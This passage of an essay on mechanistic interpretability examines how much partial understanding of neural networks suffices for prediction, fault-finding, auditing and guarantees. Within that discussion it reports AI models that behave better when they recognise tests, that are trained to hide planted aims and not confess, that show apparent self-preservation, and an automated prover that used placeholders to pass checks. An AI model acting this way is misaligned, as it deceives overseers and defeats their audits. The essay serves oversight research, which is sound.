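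Unlike the changes that Ladner and Althoff found when they reworded a sentence, this instability appeared with the same model and inputs. The cause could be fairly harmless. If a model has many millions of features, each autoencoder may find a different sample of them, so the resulting lists would be incomplete but wouldn't conflict. Or each autoencoder may divide the same activations in its own way, as in the example of cat and bread. The 30 percent figure alone doesn't show which is happening. A researcher could find out more by changing a feature that only one autoencoder found and checking whether the model's behavior changes as expected from the feature's label.

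### Quine's rabbit

W. V. O. Quine doubted that even complete evidence could settle what a word means. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit parts", since wherever there is a rabbit, there are undetached parts of one. Quine argued that either choice would fit everything the speakers ever say or do, given suitable adjustments to the rest of the translation. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

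In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) compares AI systems to Quine's linguist. His example is an image classifier that associated the label "wolf" with snow because all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. He argues that people face a similar difficulty in working out what such a system refers to, and concludes that any hope of explaining these systems completely is undoubtedly in vain.

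The wolf example doesn't support such a general conclusion, because researchers can get the evidence that the training photographs lacked. They can show the classifier a snowy field without a wolf, and a wolf on grass. Quine's own example is more troubling, because no photograph could show a rabbit without its undetached parts.

Unlike Quine's linguist, who could only watch and listen, a researcher can read a network's weights. Quine would not have thought this helped, since he believed that even all the physical facts would not settle which translation is correct. But the indeterminacy he described barely hinders the search for internal reasons. A pattern in SmartCredit could stand for late payers or for stages in the lives of late payers. On either reading, a record of late payment lowered Lucie's score, and removing it would raise the score by the same amount. If this kind of indeterminacy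 exists, it also affects what people mean when they talk to one another, yet they can still learn each other's reasons, such as why a friend was late.

### The argument for a unique explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a more optimistic view. They define a network's *ur-explanation* as the ideal explanation of its behavior in terms of the structures it has learned. To argue that researchers can find it, they adapt the "no miracles" argument, which Putnam used in defense of science. If electrons didn't exist, it would be a miracle that theories about electrons predict so many new results correctly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this reasoning twice:

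1. Some networks are extremely successful at predicting cases they have never seen.
2. This would be a miracle if their internal structures didn't correspond, at least roughly, to real structures in the world.
3. So these networks contain representations, and there is an ur-explanation to find.
4. Suppose a researcher's explanation successfully predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm the representations it describes.
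5. It would be a miracle if such an explanation didn't roughly match the ur-explanation.
6. So there is good reason to believe that it does.

They also state in their summary that the ur-explanation is unique. They give no separate argument for this, and it doesn't follow from the steps above. The argument gives a reason to believe a successful explanation when it has no successful rival. If two explanations contradict each other and both succeed, at least one has succeeded without being true, which is a miracle in the argument's sense. This seems to happen all the time in the tiny networks that Méloux and colleagues studied.

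Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that those explanations weren't successful enough. Reproducing the outputs of XOR for four inputs is so easy that few people would call it a miracle if a false explanation did it. This is a good reply, but it limits the argument to explanations that have passed much harder tests.

Their claim that only one explanation is correct also has to be consistent with their view that the right level of detail depends on what the interpreter wants. At most, then, there could be one correct explanation at each level of detail. Nobody disputes that the complete record of a network's calculations is unique, but it isn't the kind of explanation anyone was looking for.

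### Testing explanations where they disagree

An explanation can gain credibility by predicting results beyond those used to construct it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this fruitfulness and count it among the most important qualities for choosing between explanations.

When Sutter and colleagues trained their map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. It had probably learned something about particular names instead of finding a general variable in the model. This result is the strongest practical reply to their own theorem, which guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that anyone could learn it from limited examples or that it would work on new ones. The reply is only partial, because the same kind of map did work on new sentences with familiar names.

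New inputs are most informative when the rival explanations disagree about them. If one engineer blames Lucie's late payments and the other her address, the bank can check the network's decisions about people on her street who have always paid on time. It can also take two applicants on the same street and swap the activations that supposedly represent lateness. An explanation that keeps predicting correctly in such cases deserves much more confidence than one that only fits the cases its author chose.

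Two explanations may make the same predictions for every possible input and intervention. Méloux and colleagues mention an example from physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different quantities but make the same predictions. Physicists can understand a pendulum with either version, and they use whichever is more convenient. If two accounts of SmartCredit were equivalent in this way, it would be sensible to say that they describe the same reasons in different terms. They could not differ on whether Lucie's address had lowered her score, because an intervention would reveal the difference.

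### True descriptions at different levels of detail

Some disagreements disappear once researchers notice that they are describing a network at different levels of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the clock and pizza networks differ in their details but follow the same more abstract algorithm. Someone who calls them two methods and someone who calls them one may therefore both be right.

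Features can also divide into smaller ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the patterns that a first one had found. The second one split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This suggests that a model may have no single set of basic concepts for researchers to list, though it doesn't show that "Einstein" is the wrong description.

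Several descriptions of the same network can be true, but not every description is. A rough account should follow from a more detailed one by leaving out details. "SmartCredit marked Lucie down for her address" follows from "SmartCredit marked her down because many people on her street had defaulted". It contradicts an account in which her address had no effect, so at most one of those two is true.

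### Two accounts of shuffled cards

Researchers have proposed conflicting explanations of networks that learned group multiplication. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. Doing one rearrangement after another has the same effect as a single rearrangement, and the network has to predict which one for each of the 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs.

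In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks solve this task by extending the dial method. The network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, or table of numbers. It multiplies two matrices and compares the result with the matrix for each possible answer. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Dashiell Stander and colleagues concluded instead that the networks sort rearrangements into classes called cosets, such as all those that move the top card to third place, and find the answer from the classes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the two explanations as apparently valid but inconsistent with each other.

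Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues compared the two earlier explanations in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) by testing whether each could help prove that a network was accurate. Anyone can measure the network's accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation, because the explanation shows which cases will turn out alike. A wrong or vague explanation doesn't make this possible. Wu and colleagues couldn't prove a useful minimum from either explanation alone.

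They then found structure in the networks that related the two accounts. The weights involved a limited set of vectors, which the matrices only rearranged. Rearrangements of five cards show how matrices and cosets can be two views of the same thing. Each rearrangement can be written as a table with one column per card and a single 1 in each column to show where that card goes. This table is a matrix. All the rearrangements with the same first column send the first card to the same place, so they form a coset. A researcher could therefore find matrices by looking at whole tables or cosets by looking at single columns.

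With the new explanation, Wu and colleagues could guarantee at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained on this task, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair. They couldn't give as strong a guarantee for the other 55 percent, so some of those networks may work in a way that nobody has yet described.

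## What partial comprehension is enough for

How much people have to understand about a network depends on what they want to do. Wu and colleagues couldn't guarantee 95 percent accuracy for more than half of their networks, but anyone who only wanted to know what one of those networks would answer could have given it two rearrangements and read the output. A bank that wants to predict SmartCredit's scores, a regulator looking for discrimination and an engineer who has to promise that it will never discriminate need very different amounts of knowledge about the same network.

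Partial comprehension means correctly understanding some of a system's internal reasons. It is enough for a purpose if the reasons a person has missed can't prevent her from achieving that purpose.

| Purpose | What she has to understand | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behavior | the considerations that matter in the cases the system will meet | a confident prediction is wrong about a new kind of case |
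| Finding a fault | one reason that leads to bad outputs | she misses the fault, or blames the wrong cause |
| Changing a trait | something that controls the trait, and what else it controls | the trait comes back in new situations, or something else changes too |
| Detecting a hidden aim | enough to tell the aim apart from other explanations of the same behavior | she clears a system that has the aim, or accuses one that doesn't |
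| Guaranteeing that something never happens | a limit on what every part of the system can do, explained or not | one exception |
| Learning science from a model | the part of the model's method that is also true of the world | she learns a quirk of the model |

### Predicting behavior and finding faults

Understanding a model helps with prediction mainly when nobody knows in advance which questions will come up. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this error. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text. This explained the error and made it easy to predict the effect of other labels, even though the researchers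 understood only a small part of CLIP.

To predict a behavior, a person has to know both what it is and when it happens. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that sends prompts to two models and reports how their behavior differs. In one test, researchers gave one model a hidden rule to reply in French whenever the prompt was under 30 words long. The agent reported French replies to prompts under about 175 characters, which is close enough to predict most cases. In another test, a model changed the indentation of its Python code only if the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the indentation but not the link to animals, so anyone relying on its report would have expected the change in all of the model's Python code. Overall, Google DeepMind found the agent much better at identifying behaviors than their triggers.

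A model's behavior alone is often a good place to start looking for faults. Comparing two versions of a model also narrows the search. Anthropic likens this to how programmers approve a software update by reading the 50 lines that changed, not the million that stayed the same. But a comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

One example is enough to prove that a fault exists, whatever people later learn about the rest of the network. Natural Language Autoencoders helped researchers trace Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training examples, which could be fixed even though most of the model was still unexplained.

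An investigator who observes a model's behavior can still be wrong about its cause. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's researchers investigated behavior that looked like a model trying to preserve itself and traced it to ambiguous instructions. Clearer wording would fix that problem but not a model that really put its own survival first, and an investigator who looked only at the behavior wouldn't have known which problem she had.

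### Changing a trait

Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. But the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one, which made the result less reassuring. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behavior rose from 0 to about 8 percent.

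The most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better. Google DeepMind concludes that the researchers' very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside Sonnet was enough.

Partial comprehension was enough to change Sonnet's behavior, but more is needed to treat the 8 percent as its true rate of misbehavior. The vector might have caused some of the bad behavior through side effects, which Google DeepMind names as a core difficulty with such experiments. The vector also removed only part of the problem, so the true rate could be higher.

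A lesson from one model may not carry over to the next. Shah and Farquhar report that Google's Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognized a test, because it treated the test as one of strategic ability. Someone who had studied Sonnet might have expected it to behave better. To predict the effect of removing a model's awareness that it is being tested, a researcher has to know what the model takes the test to measure.

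Changing a trait can also go wrong when researchers misunderstand what else depends on it, as when Anthropic made Mythos more aggressive by suppressing its "security risk" features.

Engineers can sometimes work on a model's trait without understanding its mechanism if they know which stage of training produces it. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from its initial training on text combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, seems to contribute much less. The researchers don't claim that this holds for other models. An engineer who wants to change one of these properties in Gemini can start with the example answers, even if she doesn't know which weights they affect.

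### Detecting a hidden aim

A model with a hidden aim may behave well whenever anyone is checking. Amodei compares asking it about its aims to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may reveal something but is unreliable. Researchers usually test other methods by planting an aim in a model and seeing whether auditors who haven't been told the aim can find it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or holding secret geopolitical loyalties. Half of the models learned the behavior from sample conversations and half from invented documents that described it. All were then trained not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about its behavior.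 The researchers counted an audit as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. It did best, at 58.0 percent, with a tool that wrote many varied openings and had the model continue them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools for looking inside the model helped only with some targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker kind of training against confession. Steering the model toward honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 percent.

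An extra tool can hurt an auditor's performance. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced good evidence when tested alone often didn't help the auditor. The auditor might hardly use the tool, mistake noise for evidence, or fail to work out what the right evidence meant. A stronger auditor might make better use of the same tools, so these figures measure the auditor as well as the tools.

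These results also come from a fairly forgiving test. One right guess in ten gives investigators a lead to follow but not a conclusion. Because every model had a planted behavior, the success rate doesn't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. Google DeepMind checked for this kind of error by giving its agent two identical models, and the agent rarely reported a difference.

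Planted aims may also be unusually easy to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Auditors found the racial biases most often and the age biases least often. When they had no tools for looking inside the models, their success closely tracked how often a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. Aims that a model never puts into words are more worrying, and they may be harder to find.

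Planting an aim in a model can also make the aim harder to pick out. When Google DeepMind's agent compared an ordinary model with a version trained to assume that its user was a woman, it missed the assumption and reported instead that the altered model gave shorter answers with less formatting, which appeared to be true. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the training, which had changed the model much more than intended. Training a real model also changes many things at once, so its auditor would face the same difficulty.

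Auditors will have less reasoning to examine if models can do more of it without writing it down. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do about 7.2 arithmetic steps in a row during a single pass through its layers, compared with 4.1 for the next best models. He also describes WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions for testing how well tools that turn activations into text can recover such intermediate steps.

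Even a perfect reading of those steps might not settle whether a model was deceiving anyone. Lewis Smith points out that researchers trying to detect strategic deception first have to work out how a description of someone's intentions relates to a description of an algorithm. If SmartCredit's successor told Lucie something false, a circuit diagram could show where the false sentence came from, but calling it a lie would also require a claim about what the system believed and was trying to achieve. Shah and Farquhar say that evaluations that could withstand deliberate deception would be hugely important but seem very intractable.

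### Why a guarantee is different

Suppose SmartCredit's engineers want to promise that nobody who has always paid on time will score below 600. They can write the score of any applicant x as

s(x) = a(x) + r(x)

where a(x) is the part their explanation accounts for and r(x) is everything else. Say the explained part is at least 620 for every punctual applicant. The promise then holds if r(x) is never below −20 for any of them, including people who haven't applied yet. It isn't enough for r(x) to be small on average, since it could still take 300 points from one applicant.

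A regulator can show that the promise is false by finding one punctual applicant with a score below 600. Her job is much easier than that of the engineers, who can't ignore the rest of the network.

The engineers don't have to explain the rest of the model if they can limit what it can do. Proofs like those of Wu and colleagues calculate the worst effect that the unexplained part could have. Some guarantees require no understanding of the model at all. For example, a single line of code can keep every score above 300. But no one knows how to write a line of code that keeps a language model from ever deceiving a user. In large models, the unexplained part is also big, and nobody has found a useful limit on its effects.

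Testing is a poor substitute for understanding a model's reasons. If 10,000 randomly chosen cases produce no failures, a standard rule of thumb gives 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. A model that answers a billion questions could still fail 300,000 times. The estimate also assumes that future questions resemble the test cases, and people trying to make a model misbehave will choose questions that don't.

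Interventions have a similar weakness. When a researcher removes part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate for it, an effect called self-repair. The researcher may then see no change and wrongly conclude that the removed part doesn't matter. Google DeepMind lists self-repair among its reasons for thinking that near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach.

In the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he doesn't see "a realistic world" in which people understand enough of a model's complexities to give the robust guarantees some want. His view carries some weight because he led the 2023 study that explained how a small network does modular addition. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarized his view by saying that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead".

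### Learning science from a model

A biologist can use a network to learn about proteins without understanding all of it. She needs to understand a regularity the network uses and then check it against real proteins, because it might be true only of the network or of the data it learned from. A fault elsewhere in the network won't spoil the discovery. Amodei notes that models have become good at predicting protein and DNA data without giving biologists much insight, and that interpretability has begun to help.

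Sometimes people can learn from what a model writes without looking inside it. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used methods from algebraic number theory, a field developed for quite different purposes. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) recounts how nine mathematicians checked the proof and rewrote it in a form others could use. They had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument, but they did not need to know which activations produced it.

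Leaving the checking to software isn't always safe. One team used an automated system to translate the Erdős result into Lean, a formal language that lets a program verify each step. Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. Another team completed a translation by assuming the two deepest results the proof relied on.

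Park also argues that researchers could decode the network that adds on dials only because they already knew the mathematics of frequencies. He thinks researchers have only fragments for the largest models, and that "fragments are not a theory". This is a fair description of the field, but scientists have often learned a great deal from fragments. For example, grandmasters learned ideas from AlphaZero without having a theory of it.

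### What interpretability should aim for

Amodei wants a "brain scan" for AI models that would very likely find many kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Engineers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again. In 2025 he wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His evidence included an exercise in which one team planted a problem in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

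A scan can find most problems with only partial comprehension, so the difficulty of giving guarantees is not an objection to it. But people will also want to draw conclusions when a scan finds nothing, which requires knowing how often it misses real problems. The AuditBench results suggest that current methods miss a lot, at least when used by an auditor of modest ability.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers are studying models at too low a level. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. They doubt that anyone could reduce an advanced model's behavior to a paragraph, because if that were possible, engineers probably wouldn't have needed such a large model. A shorter account leaves out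 the unusual cases, where the danger often lies.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think interpretability research has a poor record. One method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, but its pictures barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. Other researchers spent months finding the neurons responsible for one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, but their explanation weakened when they slightly changed the format of the question. Hendrycks and Hiscott would start from patterns across many neurons that correspond to whole traits, such as honesty, and adjust those patterns directly.

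Their argument about unusual cases is a strong reason not to hope for guarantees. It is a weaker reason not to use interpretability to find faults, since a fault can be an unusual case that someone has managed to explain. Results since 2025 are mixed for their own approach. The vector that changed Sonnet's behavior in tests is the kind of tool they recommend, and it worked without a detailed account of any circuit. But steering toward honesty, a tool of the same kind, was among the failures in AuditBench.

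Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view of the practical prospects. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations. It later decided that this measure had taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful. For example, the team had expected classifiers built from the autoencoders' features to hold up better on unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly didn't. It now recommends choosing a task with a checkable result, such as finding an aim planted in a model, and trying the simplest method first. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports this recommendation with the Sonnet case.

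Shah and Farquhar report that by July 2026 the team had helped put probes into Google's production systems to catch misuse, and that its comparison agents had helped several projects on training safer models. These are real uses, but in all of them someone can check whether the method worked. Nobody knows the right answer in advance when looking for a hidden aim in a real model, so the approach depends on planted aims being similar enough to real ones.

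In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Another commenter answered that the great majority of progress comes in small steps. The team wants ambitious reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several, and would judge it by its results on tasks.

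Kästner and Crook argue that safety in dangerous uses requires knowing how a system's parts work together as a whole, because people can't test every input it might meet. They cite a draft of the European Union's AI Act, which would have required overseers of high-risk systems to "fully understand" their capacities and limitations. The version the EU adopted in 2024 requires them to "properly understand" the relevant ones.

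The main example of partial comprehension is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit with about 50,000 weights that detects curves by first detecting short lines and then combining them. They set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is strong evidence that they understood the circuit, but it is only one circuit in the first five layers. The CLIP example also shows that understanding part of a network can be useful.

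Understanding the whole, in Kästner and Crook's sense, requires less than full comprehension. They think fairly abstract descriptions will often do, and that low-stakes uses may not need even those. Whether an abstract description of the whole would make a system safe depends on the details it omits. For example, an airport scanner that mistook a gun for an apple because of a paper label would be dangerous even if its operators understood everything else about it well.

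### Whether AI systems face a double standard

People trust doctors, pilots and loan officers without knowing how their brains work. In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. In an example from Hendrycks and Hiscott, a driver may be unable to say why she picked one parking space over the next. Cappelen and Dever observe that people have always given reasons without knowing how brains compute. If nobody needs to fully comprehend a loan officer, it seems unfair to require that people fully comprehend a credit-scoring system like SmartCredit.

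One reply is that people share a psychology. Lucie has never seen inside a loan officer's head, but she and his manager both know roughly what tempts, tires and embarrasses him, which helps them predict his mistakes. He may favor a friend or misread a form late on a Friday, but he won't mistake an apple for a phone because of a label. When a person does well on a varied set of cases, others can reasonably expect him to do well on similar ones, because they know from long experience which human abilities go together. They have much less basis for expecting this of a network.

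People also have long experience with one another. Banks have employed loan officers for centuries and have learned which frauds and prejudices to watch for. They check references, audit files and dismiss people who cheat. An AI system's good behavior in tests is weaker evidence if the system behaves differently when it detects a test. Employees also act differently when watched, but their managers have a fair idea of what they do unobserved.

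These differences are matters of degree. Language models learned from human writing and make many recognizably human mistakes, and the record of their behavior grows every day. But each new model may behave differently from the last, so some of that record goes out of date. A prejudice in SmartCredit also affects everyone who applies, rather than only one loan officer's customers.

Kästner and Crook add that people often trust a technology because they believe that someone understands it deeply. Most passengers couldn't explain why a plane stays up, but they assume that its engineers could. The same assumption about a large language model is false. People trust one another without relying on an expert who understands them that deeply, which suggests that deep understanding is one of several good bases for trust. Fewer of the other bases are available for an unfamiliar kind of system with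 a short track record.

It is a double standard to insist on full comprehension before using an AI system for any purpose, but not to want more evidence about SmartCredit than about a loan officer. Some demands apply equally to both. In the United States, a lender that turns someone down must be able to give the specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision.
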